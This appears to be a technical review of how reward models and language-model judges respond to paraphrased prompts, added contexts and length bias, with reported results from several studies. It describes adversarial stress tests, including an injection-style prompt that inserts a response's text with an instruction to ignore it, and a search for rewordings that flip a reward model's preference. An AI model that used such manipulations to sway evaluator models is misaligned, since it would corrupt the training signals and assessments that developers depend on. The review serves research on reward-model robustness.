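DPO puts its log ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula during training, so the implied reward is a Bradley-Terry score too. The DPO models are the closest to a response-only scorer. Their rankings are about as stable as those of the best scalar model, but they barely follow the prompt. The Tulu reward model and the Tulu DPO model share a base model and both rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, but the reward model was more accurate, so how a network computes its score clearly matters too.

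The other methods use a general-purpose language model as a judge and don't produce Bradley-Terry scores. The verifier's score is the log probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good. Other judges rate each response from 1 to 10 or rank all four together. A fourth method, EndoRM, adds up the log probabilities that a language model assigns to the response's tokens, weighting each token 7% less than the one before. The weight falls below a tenth by the 33rd token, so the score depends mostly on the opening words. EndoRM still reached 61.3% pairwise accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probably because a few opening words can show how formal a response is.

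When a judge marks responses from 1 to 10, two responses can get the same mark, and the benchmark counts that tie as an error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 30.0% on pairs this way, well below a response-only scorer, but many of its errors may have been ties rather than reversed rankings. The instructions for the verifier and for the judges that mark or rank responses mention relevance, accuracy and usefulness but not style or audience. That doesn't help with the four responses about armed robbery, which are all relevant and broadly accurate. Better instructions might well improve these results.

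### Why the ranked lists change so much

When Qwen3-235B ranks all four responses at once, it is almost exactly as accurate as the best scalar model, but it repeats its ranking in only 16.34% of groups. *RMGAP* attributes this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in one step, though two other causes may contribute.

The evaluation shuffles the four responses before showing them to the judge, so that a judge that favours the first response doesn't always help the same one. However, the new order may itself change the ranking. A scalar model isn't affected because it scores each response separately.

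Judges can also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this for 25 language-model judges by giving each judge an item twice with one wording of its instructions and twice with another. On all four tasks, judges agreed with themselves less across wordings than on identical instructions, and the gap was largest when they rated summaries from 1 to 5.

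Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions rather than a user's request, so we can't tell from their results how much of the ranked lists' inconsistency comes from paraphrasing. Measuring that would require the same judge to rank the same responses twice, presented in the same order under an identical prompt. They also warn that a judge with very poor agreement with itself can appear less sensitive to rewording, because its agreement is already too low to fall much further.

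A scalar network normally gives the same text the same score, so the changes in the Skywork model's rankings come from the paraphrases.

### How certain are the correct answers?

A language model wrote each item's prompt for one of the responses, and that response counts as correct. Two other language models rated the responses and prompts, a third settled disagreements, and the benchmark's creators checked a random 20% of items by hand. They report no human score on the task, so it is unclear how close to 100% a careful reader would get.

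In the armed-robbery item, the workshop prompt asks for the potential consequences of the crime, but the chatty response never mentions them, while the formal paragraph mentions long prison sentences. Most people would probably still choose the chatty response for teenagers because of its tone, but the label makes the choice look clearer than it is. Similarly, the prompt for a detailed legal analysis asks how robbers typically operate, and the intended response contains little about that.

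The paraphrases are imperfect too, because they change the tone. The request for the basics begins with "Hey", which suggests that the user would welcome an informal answer, but both paraphrases drop the greeting and begin with "Please describe". A reward model that gives the informal response a slightly lower score under the paraphrases may be responding to that real difference.

The automatic check on paraphrases would not catch this, because it requires only a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 between a prompt and its paraphrase. For their test, Shen and colleagues deliberately paired questions that had different answers but similarities between 0.75 and 0.9. The two projects used different embedding models, so their scales may not match, but passing a threshold of 0.70 is weak evidence that two prompts mean the same thing.

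The benchmark also covers only preferences about style, in English. A model could do poorly on it and still give a low score to a recipe containing peanuts when the prompt mentions a peanut allergy. Real users may state their preferences less clearly than in these prompts, or care about several things at once.

### Ordinary paraphrases and irrelevant details

Paraphrasing also changes rankings in other tests, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to this benchmark. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase the prompt and both responses in RewardBench comparisons, without searching for paraphrases that caused errors. Accuracy for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an earlier model in the same series, fell from 91% to 75%, so at least 16% of pairs changed order. Most of the other scalar models lost between 8 and 15 points, and generative judges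 also became less accurate.

Random letter substitutions in the same texts lowered the Skywork model's accuracy only to 85%. Surprisingly, fluent paraphrases lowered it more. This may be because paraphrasing gives both responses the same writer's style, which could remove a feature that the reward model relied on. Paraphrasing could also remove a real difference in quality, so some of the reversals here may not be mistakes.

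In another test, Wu and colleagues changed only the prompt and kept both responses the same. They put the text of the better response before the user's request, followed by an instruction to ignore it. The user still wanted the same thing, so any new error is an unwarranted reversal. The same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B's fell from 87% to 44%, so at least 43% of its preferences must have reversed. Few real prompts look like this, but the result shows how much an irrelevant addition can change the gap between the two responses' scores.

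Much smaller changes to the prompt can also move the gap between responses. In the study of demographic details in prompts, changing the person's race moved the gap between responses written for the two versions by 0.178 on average. Changing the person's gender moved it by 0.291, even though the researchers used prompts where gender should make no difference to the answer.

The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best scalar model in the table above. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* measures how far scores shift rather than how many preferences reverse, but a shift of that size will reverse any pair whose score gap was smaller than the shift and in the opposite direction.

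### Rewriting the responses until the order reverses

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed, looks for rewordings of the responses that reverse a preference, and then examines what changes inside the network. Because the prompt stays the same, these reversals don't count as unwarranted in the sense used here, but they show how easily small changes in wording can change the sign of a reward gap.

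The search begins with a pair that the reward model ranks correctly. Each round finds the five places in each response where changes would affect the reward gap most, and GPT-4o rewrites those places while trying to preserve the meaning. The search stops when the ranking reverses or after 15 rounds.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF pairs ranked correctly at first | Share of these reversed | TruthfulQA pairs ranked correctly at first | Share of these reversed |
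|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |

These rates don't estimate how often an ordinary paraphrase reverses a preference, because the search keeps trying and stops as soon as it succeeds. If each round had an independent 3.5% chance of reversing the order, 15 rounds would reverse 41% of pairs. (The real rounds aren't independent, since each one edits the result of the last.) The TruthfulQA figures need particular care because the pairs that the models ranked correctly may have been unusually close. This data set tests whether models prefer true answers to common misconceptions, and all three reward models started well below the 50% expected from guessing.

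GPT-4o's rewrites can also change a response's tone. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better, and the preferred response gently suggests other ways to handle stress. The rewritten version opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". The advice is the same, but some people would find the new tone less suitable.

### What the internal features show

The study uses a sparse autoencoder to see what happens inside the reward model. The autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the model's internal vector in terms of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature ideally corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, whereas the numbers in the original vector tend to mix many properties.

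The researchers compared the features of the two responses in each pair and used these comparisons to train a small classifier to distinguish original pairs from rewritten pairs whose order had reversed. On HH-RLHF pairs, the classifier was right 92% to 95% of the time for the three reward models, compared with only 51% to 56% for the same kind of classifier using the original vectors. Many features that were rarely active in the original responses became active in the rewritten ones. The researchers call these "unstable features" and argue that the reward models rely on them too heavily.

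The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all the rewritten pairs in the comparison had changed order. The classifier could therefore succeed by recognising GPT-4o's writing rather than the cause of the reversal. When Claude did the rewriting instead, accuracy for the Llama-based Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. That is well above chance, but the drop suggests the classifier had learned something about GPT-4o's style. A better comparison would include rewritten pairs that kept their original order.

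For more direct evidence, the researchers suppressed the 200 features whose activity had risen most after rewriting, then scored the responses again. For the same Skywork model, this restored the correct order in 29.5% of the reversed HH-RLHF pairs but also reversed 14.2% of the original pairs that the model had ranked correctly. Some of these features therefore seem to influence the order, but the model also uses them to rank responses correctly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that paraphrasing affects features closely tied to the meaning of the text, which would make it hard to remove the errors without losing useful information.

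## Training on contexts that reverse the preference

Most of the reward models discussed so far learned from data that showed each pair of responses under a single prompt. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data sets, in which the same two responses appear with two contexts and each context makes a different response better. Dou and colleagues later used these data sets to test for missed reversals. Pitis and colleagues also trained a reward model on them, which can show whether a model that gives each response a single score can learn reversals.

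### Two students and a pizza essay

RPR contains more than 20,000 records, each with a request, a context and a preference between two responses. The request and the context together form the prompt x.

In one item, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A mentions vitamin C and fibre and traces the topping to Canada in the 1960s. Response B discusses sales of Hawaiian pizza and the supply of pineapple. The context comes in two versions, a short criterion and a longer scenario.

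| Version | Context that favours response A | Context that favours response B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Uses verified nutritional facts and historical data | Considers the economic impact on the food industry |
| Scenario | A student is writing for a nutrition class | A student is preparing for a business studies competition |

Each response is a single paragraph that ends with a statement of what the essay will cover. Both therefore fail the request for a five-paragraph essay in the same way, and only the context distinguishes them.

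GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses, starting from 42,000 UltraFeedback requests with no single correct answer. For each request, it was instructed to write two criteria that reasonable people might hold and that were not direct opposites, along with a good response for each criterion. It then wrote the scenarios and rejected items that failed a list of requirements. This left 10,167 response pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no requests in common.

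### Why a general preference doesn't help

A response-only scorer gets 50% on RPR, as it did on Contrast Instructions. A model given the request but not the context also gets 50%, because the request stays the same when the preference reverses. When Pitis and colleagues left out the context, all nine models they tested scored between 49% and 53%.

An earlier data set shows why this design matters. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Bench, which has 200 requests, 200 criteria and 2,000 response pairs. Each request has five responses, one for each grade from 1 to 5, and the pairs come from these five. A response that earns a 5 on one criterion will often be better than a 2 in other ways too, so the criterion rarely changes which response is preferred.

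UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, scored 88.8% on Preference Bench without the criterion and 91.0% with it. On RPR, adding the criterion raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 87.6%. A high score on Preference Bench is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the context.

### Guessing the context and judging by it

Pitis and colleagues start from a distinction made by the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it should hold in all conceivable circumstances. Many preferences between responses aren't basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and if the prompt doesn't include this information, the rater has to guess. Pitis and colleagues think this ambiguity helps explain why people agree on only about 65% of comparisons in some preference data.

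In their model, each user has an intent that fixes the value of every response, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to those values. The prompt reveals only part of the intent, so the correct reward gap between two responses to a prompt is the average of their gaps under each possible context, weighted by how likely that context is.

A reward model can make two kinds of error here. It can assume the wrong context, or it can misjudge the responses in the right one. Let T(c) be the true gap under the actual context c, and M(c) the gap that the model would give under that context. If the model instead assumes context c′, its error satisfies

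|T(c) − M(c′)| ≤ |T(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(c′)|

The first term on the right is the error in judging the responses, and the second is the cost of assuming the wrong context.

Suppose the true gap between the pizza essays, A minus B, is −2 for the business student. The model would give −1.5 if it took the competition into account, but it scores the essays as if they were for a nutrition class and gives 1.5. Of the 3.5-point error, 0.5 comes from misjudging the essays and 3 from using the wrong context. Stating the context would remove those 3 points and correct the order, provided the model used it.

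When several contexts are possible, let p(z) be the true probability of context z and q(z) the probability that the model gives it. The bound on the error becomes

Σ p(z) · |T(z) − M(z)| + Σ |M(z)| · |p(z) − q(z)|

with both sums running over the contexts. A wrong probability matters more when the model sees a large gap under that context. The bound follows from the triangle inequality, so it holds for any reward model, but it doesn't tell us which term is larger in practice. The division also depends on how much the context reveals. A context that simply named the better response would make judging trivial, but inferring that context would be as hard as choosing the response.

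Ordinary preference data leave out such contexts, and Bradley-Terry training on this data doesn't produce the average gap that Pitis and colleagues treat as correct. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarises a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, for uniformly drawn pairs, the resulting scores rank responses by their average probability of winning.

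Bradley-Terry training can rank two responses differently from their average utility. Suppose 90% of people who ask for a high-protein dinner prefer peanut noodles to pasta by a utility gap of 0.5, and the other 10% have a peanut allergy and prefer pasta by a gap of 10. The average gap is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55, which favours pasta. But the noodles win 56% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training ranks them first. If the prompts mentioned the allergy, the model could learn a separate order for each group.

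In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a single-score reward model on part of RPR, using the preference labels without the criteria. The model was right 88% of the time when the hidden criterion concerned humour but only 33% of the time when it concerned scientific rigour. It had learned one general preference, which matched what some users wanted but not others.

### Scores before and after training on RPR

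Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model that Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) had trained on public preference data with the standard Bradley-Terry likelihood. The fine-tuning data contained about 34,000 records, about 20,000 from RPR and the rest from UltraFeedback with generic contexts such as "Overall quality". The fine-tuning made one pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

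The table gives accuracy on the RPR test items. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores do not represent current models.

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma reward model, 2B | 51.1% | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B, as judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
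| Gemma reward model after fine-tuning | not reported | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo did surprisingly badly on scenarios it had written itself. One reason may be that it rated each response separately from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random.

The fine-tuned Mistral model can have missed very few reversals. By the same arithmetic as for Contrast Instructions, an accuracy of 98.5% means that it ranked at least 97% of pairs correctly under both criteria. For scenarios, the figure is at least 92%. (These are estimates, because the no-context scores differ slightly from 50%, which suggests that the test used one context per pair.)

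This result shows that a scalar reward model can learn reversals when the data require them. The fine-tuned model still gives each response one number, but which of two responses scores higher depends on the context. The paper doesn't state the fine-tuning loss, but it defines preferences by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model was probably trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The model's small size didn't prevent it from learning reversals, since the fine-tuned Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter judge.

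A model trained on this data could lower its loss substantially by using the context. For each response pair, Pitis and colleagues drew one of the two criteria and one of the two scenarios at random. If the draws were independent, about half the pairs appeared with opposite labels. Those pairs alone would keep a response-only scorer's average loss above about 0.21, compared with 0.014 in the earlier example, where such pairs made up 2% of the records. For the other half, the random draw determined which response won, so response features couldn't predict the winners of new pairs.

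RM-Mistral-7B could already handle many reversals before this training. It scored 74.9% on scenarios, so it missed at most about half of the reversals, whereas the model that Dou and colleagues trained only on HH-RLHF missed 81%. Both are scalar Bradley-Terry models of similar size. The difference could be due to the Mistral model's much wider mix of preference data or to the instruction in its input to judge by the stated context.

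### How far the gain carried over

Pitis and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on other data sets, adding contexts to those that had none. The table compares RM-Mistral-7B before and after fine-tuning, with the context supplied both times.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Preference Bench | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless replies) | 90.5% | 91.9% |
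| RewardBench | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context written without the user's choice | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context written from the user's choice | 85.9% | 90.9% |

Multifaceted Bench is the most useful of these tests because other researchers wrote its contexts, and models score close to 50% when the contexts are removed. A gain of almost 11 points on this benchmark suggests that the model learned more than the format of RPR.

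The two Chatbot Arena rows correspond roughly to the two kinds of error in the theory. When GPT-4 had to infer a suitable criterion from only the request and the responses, fine-tuning didn't help. When its input included the user's choice, GPT-4 could write a criterion that favoured the chosen response, and the fine-tuned model followed that criterion more often. The 90.9% therefore measures how well the model follows a helpful context, and a developer couldn't expect the same result for a new user whose choice is unknown.

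Some information about a user can still greatly improve a model's predictions of that user's preferences. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the RPR test items to match five invented user profiles. The fine-tuned model agreed with these labels 80.3% of the time when given the profile and 52.8% without it. Agreement was 76.2% when the model was given a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of the user's choices.

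Learning to reverse preferences did little harm to accuracy when no context was added. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on both HHH and Chatbot Arena and rose by 2 points on RewardBench.

Supplying contexts during training isn't enough by itself. In a second run, Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on 40,000 records from the Preference Collection, the training counterpart of Preference Bench. Every record had a criterion, but the preferred response was usually better even without it. Accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell from 67.9% to 64.1%, although this run used more records than the one with RPR. The model seems to have needed examples in which the context determined which response was preferred.

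Even the model trained on RPR didn't follow every context. In one test, the context asked for bad examples and said that poor responses should get higher ratings. On Chatbot Arena, the model still chose the response that the user had originally preferred 51.8% of the time. If it had reversed all its rankings from the test without context, the figure would have been about 23%. It did better on Preference Bench, at 29.3%, but a full reversal there would have given about 9%. A developer might not want a reward model to follow such odd instructions, but the results show that the model's success on RPR didn't reflect a general ability to reverse preferences on request.

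### Contexts that were easy to judge

Pitis and colleagues wanted clear labels and accepted that this would make the items rather easy. Team members checked 100 items of each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the criterion labels and 95% of the scenario labels.

The scenarios were supposed to imply the criterion without stating it, but the pizza example nearly states it. The nutrition student wants "credible nutritional information and historical context", and response A contains the words "nutritional" and "historically", so a model could get this item right by matching words. Recognising that a peanut allergy rules out a recipe takes more knowledge, particularly if the recipe lists satay sauce without using the word "peanut".

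Real contexts also contain plenty of irrelevant information. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six models, including two Skywork reward models, user profiles with about 200 statements of values and four of style. The best model chose the right response about 75% of the time with the full profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. This is partly because the researchers kept only items that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly when given just those statements.

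When a user's values favoured one response and their preferred style favoured the other, the models more often chose the one in the preferred style. The study tested these models without further training, so it does not show how much they would improve after training on profiles in which a single relevant statement reverses the preference.

Some contexts list a user's past choices instead of describing what the user wants. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested reward models that receive such choices as examples. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels in the examples seldom changed the models' predictions, even though the examples had improved accuracy during training. The models may have learned useful information from the text of the examples without learning much from which response the user had preferred.

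## Training on biased and reversed length preferences

Fine-tuning on RPR showed that a reward model can learn reversals from suitable data. Mao and colleagues kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss but changed which pairs the model trains on first, so that it would rely less on prompt-free preferences. They tested this in two experiments on data with a known length pattern, both starting from the small language model LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct.

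The data came from SHP, which Stanford describes as 385,000 preferences between Reddit comments from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. The preferences are inferred from comment scores, not from side-by-side comparisons. A comment counts as preferred over another on the same post if it scored higher and was not posted earlier, since early comments get more exposure. The same comment can appear in several pairs, but always under the same post, so a reward model can't learn from the repetition how the order should change with the prompt.

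SHP already contained some length preference. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports that the difference in length between two responses partly predicts which one people preferred, and predicts it better in SHP than in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

### Four longer winners for every shorter one

For the first experiment, Mao and colleagues took every SHP pair in which the chosen response was longer and added a quarter as many in which it was shorter, giving the 80/20 split. At four points during training, they sampled pairs and divided each reward gap (the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's) into a prompt-free part F and a prompt-related part P.

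Under ordinary training, P increased gradually. F rose much faster for the pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for the others. A single preference for longer responses would produce this pattern. If the longer response's advantage grows from 0 to 1.39, the best value for a length-only scorer on such data, F rises by 1.39 in the first group and falls by 1.39 in the second.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a similar reliance on length without building a length bias into the data. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3.2-1B on two collections of human preferences, using 25 overlapping subsets of each. This let them compare, for every pair, models that had trained on it with models that hadn't. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple features such as length.

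Training also widened the gaps most on the easy pairs, where users had a strong preference. In one collection, the training objective used preference strength, which accounts for some of that widening. But the pattern also appeared in the other collection, where the objective didn't use preference strength.

### Setting aside pairs with a large prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy meant to stop training from strengthening preferences that the model already has regardless of the prompt. Each training step works as follows.

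1. Draw a pair at random and use the current reward model to find F, by the binary search described earlier.
2. If F is below a threshold, put the pair in the next batch. Otherwise, return it to the pool.
3. When the batch is full, train on it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Divide all the values of F from this step into two clusters, including those of the returned pairs, and find the boundary between the clusters.
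5. Set the new threshold to α × old threshold + (1 − α) × boundary.

The threshold starts at zero, and α is 0.8 or 0.9. Suppose the threshold has reached 0.5 and six pairs have prompt-free gaps of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 1.9 and 2.1. The four pairs with gaps below 0.5 go into the batch, and the other two return to the pool. The two clusters average −0.1 and 2.0, so the boundary halfway between them is 0.95. With α = 0.9, the new threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545. The threshold has to move because the typical size of F changes a lot during training, and averaging with the old threshold keeps one unusual batch from moving it too far.

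Each pair can return to the pool only a limited number of times. In one version it returns immediately, and in another it returns after the rest of the data has run out. A pair that is still above the threshold after its last return never contributes to training.

"Small" values of F include large negative ones. If F is −2, the model has a strong general preference for the rejected response, and the remedy trains on that pair early. In the 80/20 data, most such pairs have a shorter chosen response. If all the pairs with a shorter chosen response pass the threshold, along with a quarter of the others, the batch is evenly split and length no longer predicts which response was chosen.

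The selection should also correct itself to some extent. If the batches contain too many shorter winners, the model's preference for length weakens, F falls for the pairs with longer winners, and more of those pairs pass the threshold. This could be useful because *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that existing remedies for length bias often overcorrect. Another advantage is that nobody has to identify length as the problem beforehand. *DynaCF* (2026) criticises many earlier remedies for relying on fixed rules or a list of suspect features.

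Mao and colleagues give two reasons for setting aside a pair with a large F. If P is also large, the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so there is little left to learn. If P is small, another update may further strengthen the prompt-free preference.

The second reason is weaker for very large gaps. A pair with F = 3 and P = 0 has a correction factor of only 0.05, so ordinary training would hardly change the model anyway. At F = 1 and P = 0, the factor is 0.27, so skipping the pair makes much more difference.

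The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for the first experiment, averaged over three training runs.

| Training on the 80/20 data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 29.8% | 36.4% | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| With the remedy | 86.8% | 31.1% | 45.1% | 60.3% | 55.8% |

The average rose by 5.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point across runs. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model was no better than chance overall, and two categories stayed below 50% even with the remedy. A preference for length might explain part of the low Safety score, because refusals are often shorter than compliant answers.

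In the second experiment, ordinary training on unaltered SHP pairs averaged 52.0%. The artificial length bias therefore seems to have lowered the average by only 1.4 points, and the remedy raised it by more than that. The remedy may also have reduced preferences that SHP already contained, though the two experiments used different selections of data.

### A raspberry question with its label reversed

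For the second experiment, Mao and colleagues copied a random half of the training records in SHP, added a request about length to the end of each copy's prompt, and reversed its label. They added these copies to the original data, and used only half of the records to avoid doubling the training compute.

In one SHP record, for example, someone on a cooking forum wants to separate about ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds and finds tweezers too slow. Commenter A suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down the tissue of citrus fruit, and wonders whether it would work on raspberries. Commenter B says that raspberry stains fade within weeks and hopes that "she" gets nice photos of the stains on her dress. In Stanford NLP's full version of the record, A's comment has a score of 340 and B's has 166. A's comment scored higher even though it appeared two seconds later, so it is the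 preferred comment.

If the originally chosen response is the longer one, the added sentence is "Give a response that is as short as possible." Otherwise, it is a request for a response that is as long as possible. The chosen response, A, has about 60 words and B has 73, so this record gets the second request.

| Record | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The raspberry question | A, on the enzyme | B, on stains |
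| Reversed copy | The same question, plus a request for the longest possible response | B, on stains | A, on the enzyme |

A might be the longer comment if we counted characters instead of words, because it includes a web link. The added sentence would then be a request for the shortest response, and B would still win.

This reversal isn't very sensible, because B doesn't answer the question and someone who wanted a long answer would hardly choose it for 13 extra words. A reward model that fits this record learns that a request about length matters more than relevance. Other SHP pairs probably give better reversals, such as those where both comments are useful and one is much shorter.

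### How a prompt-free preference could coexist with opposite labels

Mao and colleagues report that under ordinary training F came to dominate the reward gap and strongly favoured the responses that people had originally rejected. They attribute this to the reversed copies, which are easy to overfit because length alone determines the winner.

That explanation is incomplete, because length determines the winner only together with the added sentence. For each duplicated pair, the longer response wins after one request and the shorter one after the other, so length alone doesn't predict the winner across the two records.

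A response-only scorer also could not reduce its loss by favouring the originally rejected responses. Its combined loss on two records with opposite labels is lowest when it gives both responses the same score, so training should push such a preference back towards zero.

A model that uses the added sentence can have a nonzero F and still rank both records correctly. Suppose the gap between the raspberry comments, A minus B, is 0.5 under the original question and −4 when the prompt asks for the longest response. The average loss is only 0.25. With equal weight on the two prompts, F is the midpoint, −1.75, so the prompt-free part favours B even though the model reverses its preference correctly.

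Gaps of such different sizes are quite likely here because the reversed copies follow an exact rule about length, whereas Reddit scores are hard to predict. Stanford's own 3-billion-parameter preference model reached 72.8% accuracy on its SHP and HH-RLHF helpfulness test data.

Giving weight p to a record's own prompt can make the problem worse. Suppose half of the random prompts used to estimate F have no instruction about length, and A leads by 0.5 on these. B leads by 4 on the quarter with an instruction to give the longest response, and A leads by 4 on the quarter with an instruction to give the shortest. The table shows the resulting F, again as A minus B.

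| Weighting | F for the original record | F for the reversed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts only | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 on the record's own prompt | 0.50 | −3.65 |

Both records contain the same two responses, so a truly prompt-free gap would be the same in both. With a heavy weight on the record's own prompt, the method instead counts obedience to the length request as a prompt-free preference for B. Since B is the chosen response in the reversed copy, F is a large 3.65 in its favour, and the remedy sets the copy aside. The original record has an F of 0.50, so it is much more likely to pass the threshold.

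This would explain why the remedy favoured the original pairs. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the original pairs being harder to learn. The size of the effect depends on the value of p, which is unreported. Whatever the cause, the reversed copies affected accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with reversed copies | 80.7% | 28.5% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 46.4% |
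| Remedy, with reversed copies | 84.3% | 30.9% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Ordinary, original pairs only | 84.9% | 31.3% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 52.0% |

(The four category scores in the second row average 51.3% rather than the published 51.6%.)

Ordinary training with the reversed copies lowered the average RewardBench score by 5.6 points, and more than half of the total loss came from Reasoning. RewardBench prompts don't end with the requests added to the copies, so a model that had kept the two kinds of prompt completely separate should have scored about as well as one trained without the copies. Some of what the model learned from the copies must therefore have carried over to ordinary prompts, as the gradient calculation for two similar prompts would predict.

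The remedy recovered almost all of the loss, but so did leaving the copies out. The 0.4-point difference between the two is smaller than the variation across runs. The remedy has a practical advantage because it can be used without knowing which records have reversed labels, but its score doesn't show that the model learned anything useful from those records.

The plots of F and P are more encouraging. With the remedy, both the original pairs and the reversed copies ended with F close to zero and a positive P. If those values are reliable, the model ranked many training pairs correctly in both orders. However, Mao and colleagues don't count how many duplicated pairs changed order, and the plotted values depend on the weight p.

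### Larger models and ordinary data

The larger experiments used preference data with its original length pattern. Mao and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 300,000 comparisons from RLHFlow, a public collection, and repeated the test with SHP. They also compared the remedy with RRM, which adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

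| Starting model | Training data | Ordinary | RRM | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 8B | RLHFlow | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral, 7B | RLHFlow | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| LLaMA, 8B | SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral, 7B | SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

These are RewardBench averages over three runs. The remedy scored 9 or 10 points higher than ordinary training in every row. For the LLaMA model trained on RLHFlow, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% on Safety and from 78% to 89% on Reasoning. Chat improved by only 3 points, but it started at 93%.

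Mao and colleagues tried two clustering methods and two values of α with the LLaMA model on SHP and chose the best combination. All four combinations averaged between 70% and 72%, well above the 63% for ordinary training, so the choice of settings can't explain gains of this size.

They then used the SHP-trained reward models to improve LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's answers. In best-of-n, the reward model picked the best of 4 or 32 answers. For DPO, it picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and they trained the language model on those pairs. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers against those of a reference model. AlpacaEval 2 reports an ordinary win rate and one adjusted for length, because the judge tends to favour longer answers.

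| Use of the reward model | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, with the remedy | Length-adjusted, ordinary training | Length-adjusted, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 42.5% | 45.0% | 33.2% | 38.5% |
| Best of 32 | 45.1% | 48.3% | 35.8% | 44.7% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 42.3% | 30.5% | 40.6% |

With DPO, the remedy raised the ordinary win rate by 3.5 points and the length-adjusted rate by 10.1. The standard reward model had apparently gained many of its wins through longer answers, and the remedy reduced that dependence. These win rates are better evidence about length than the RewardBench averages. RRM had a similar effect with DPO, reaching a length-adjusted rate of 39.5%, 1.1 points behind the remedy. With best of 32, it reached 41.1%, and the gap was larger.

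DPO with the remedy also raised MT-Bench scores, from 7.83 to 8.44 out of 10 on the first question of each conversation and from 6.51 to 8.03 on the follow-up. The larger gain on follow-up questions might reflect better use of the conversation, since they depend more on earlier messages, although SHP contains only single questions. Better answers from the language model also don't show how the reward model would rank two fixed responses under different prompts.

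### Whether the prompt-free gap is what matters

The remedy clearly improves accuracy, but these experiments don't show that it works by separating the prompt-free gap from the rest. At p = 1, F equals the whole reward gap, and the remedy concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin. Mao and colleagues mention this simpler selection and say that researchers have studied similar methods for training language models, but they don't include it as a baseline. If the simpler selection produced the same gains, computing F under many random prompts would be unnecessary.

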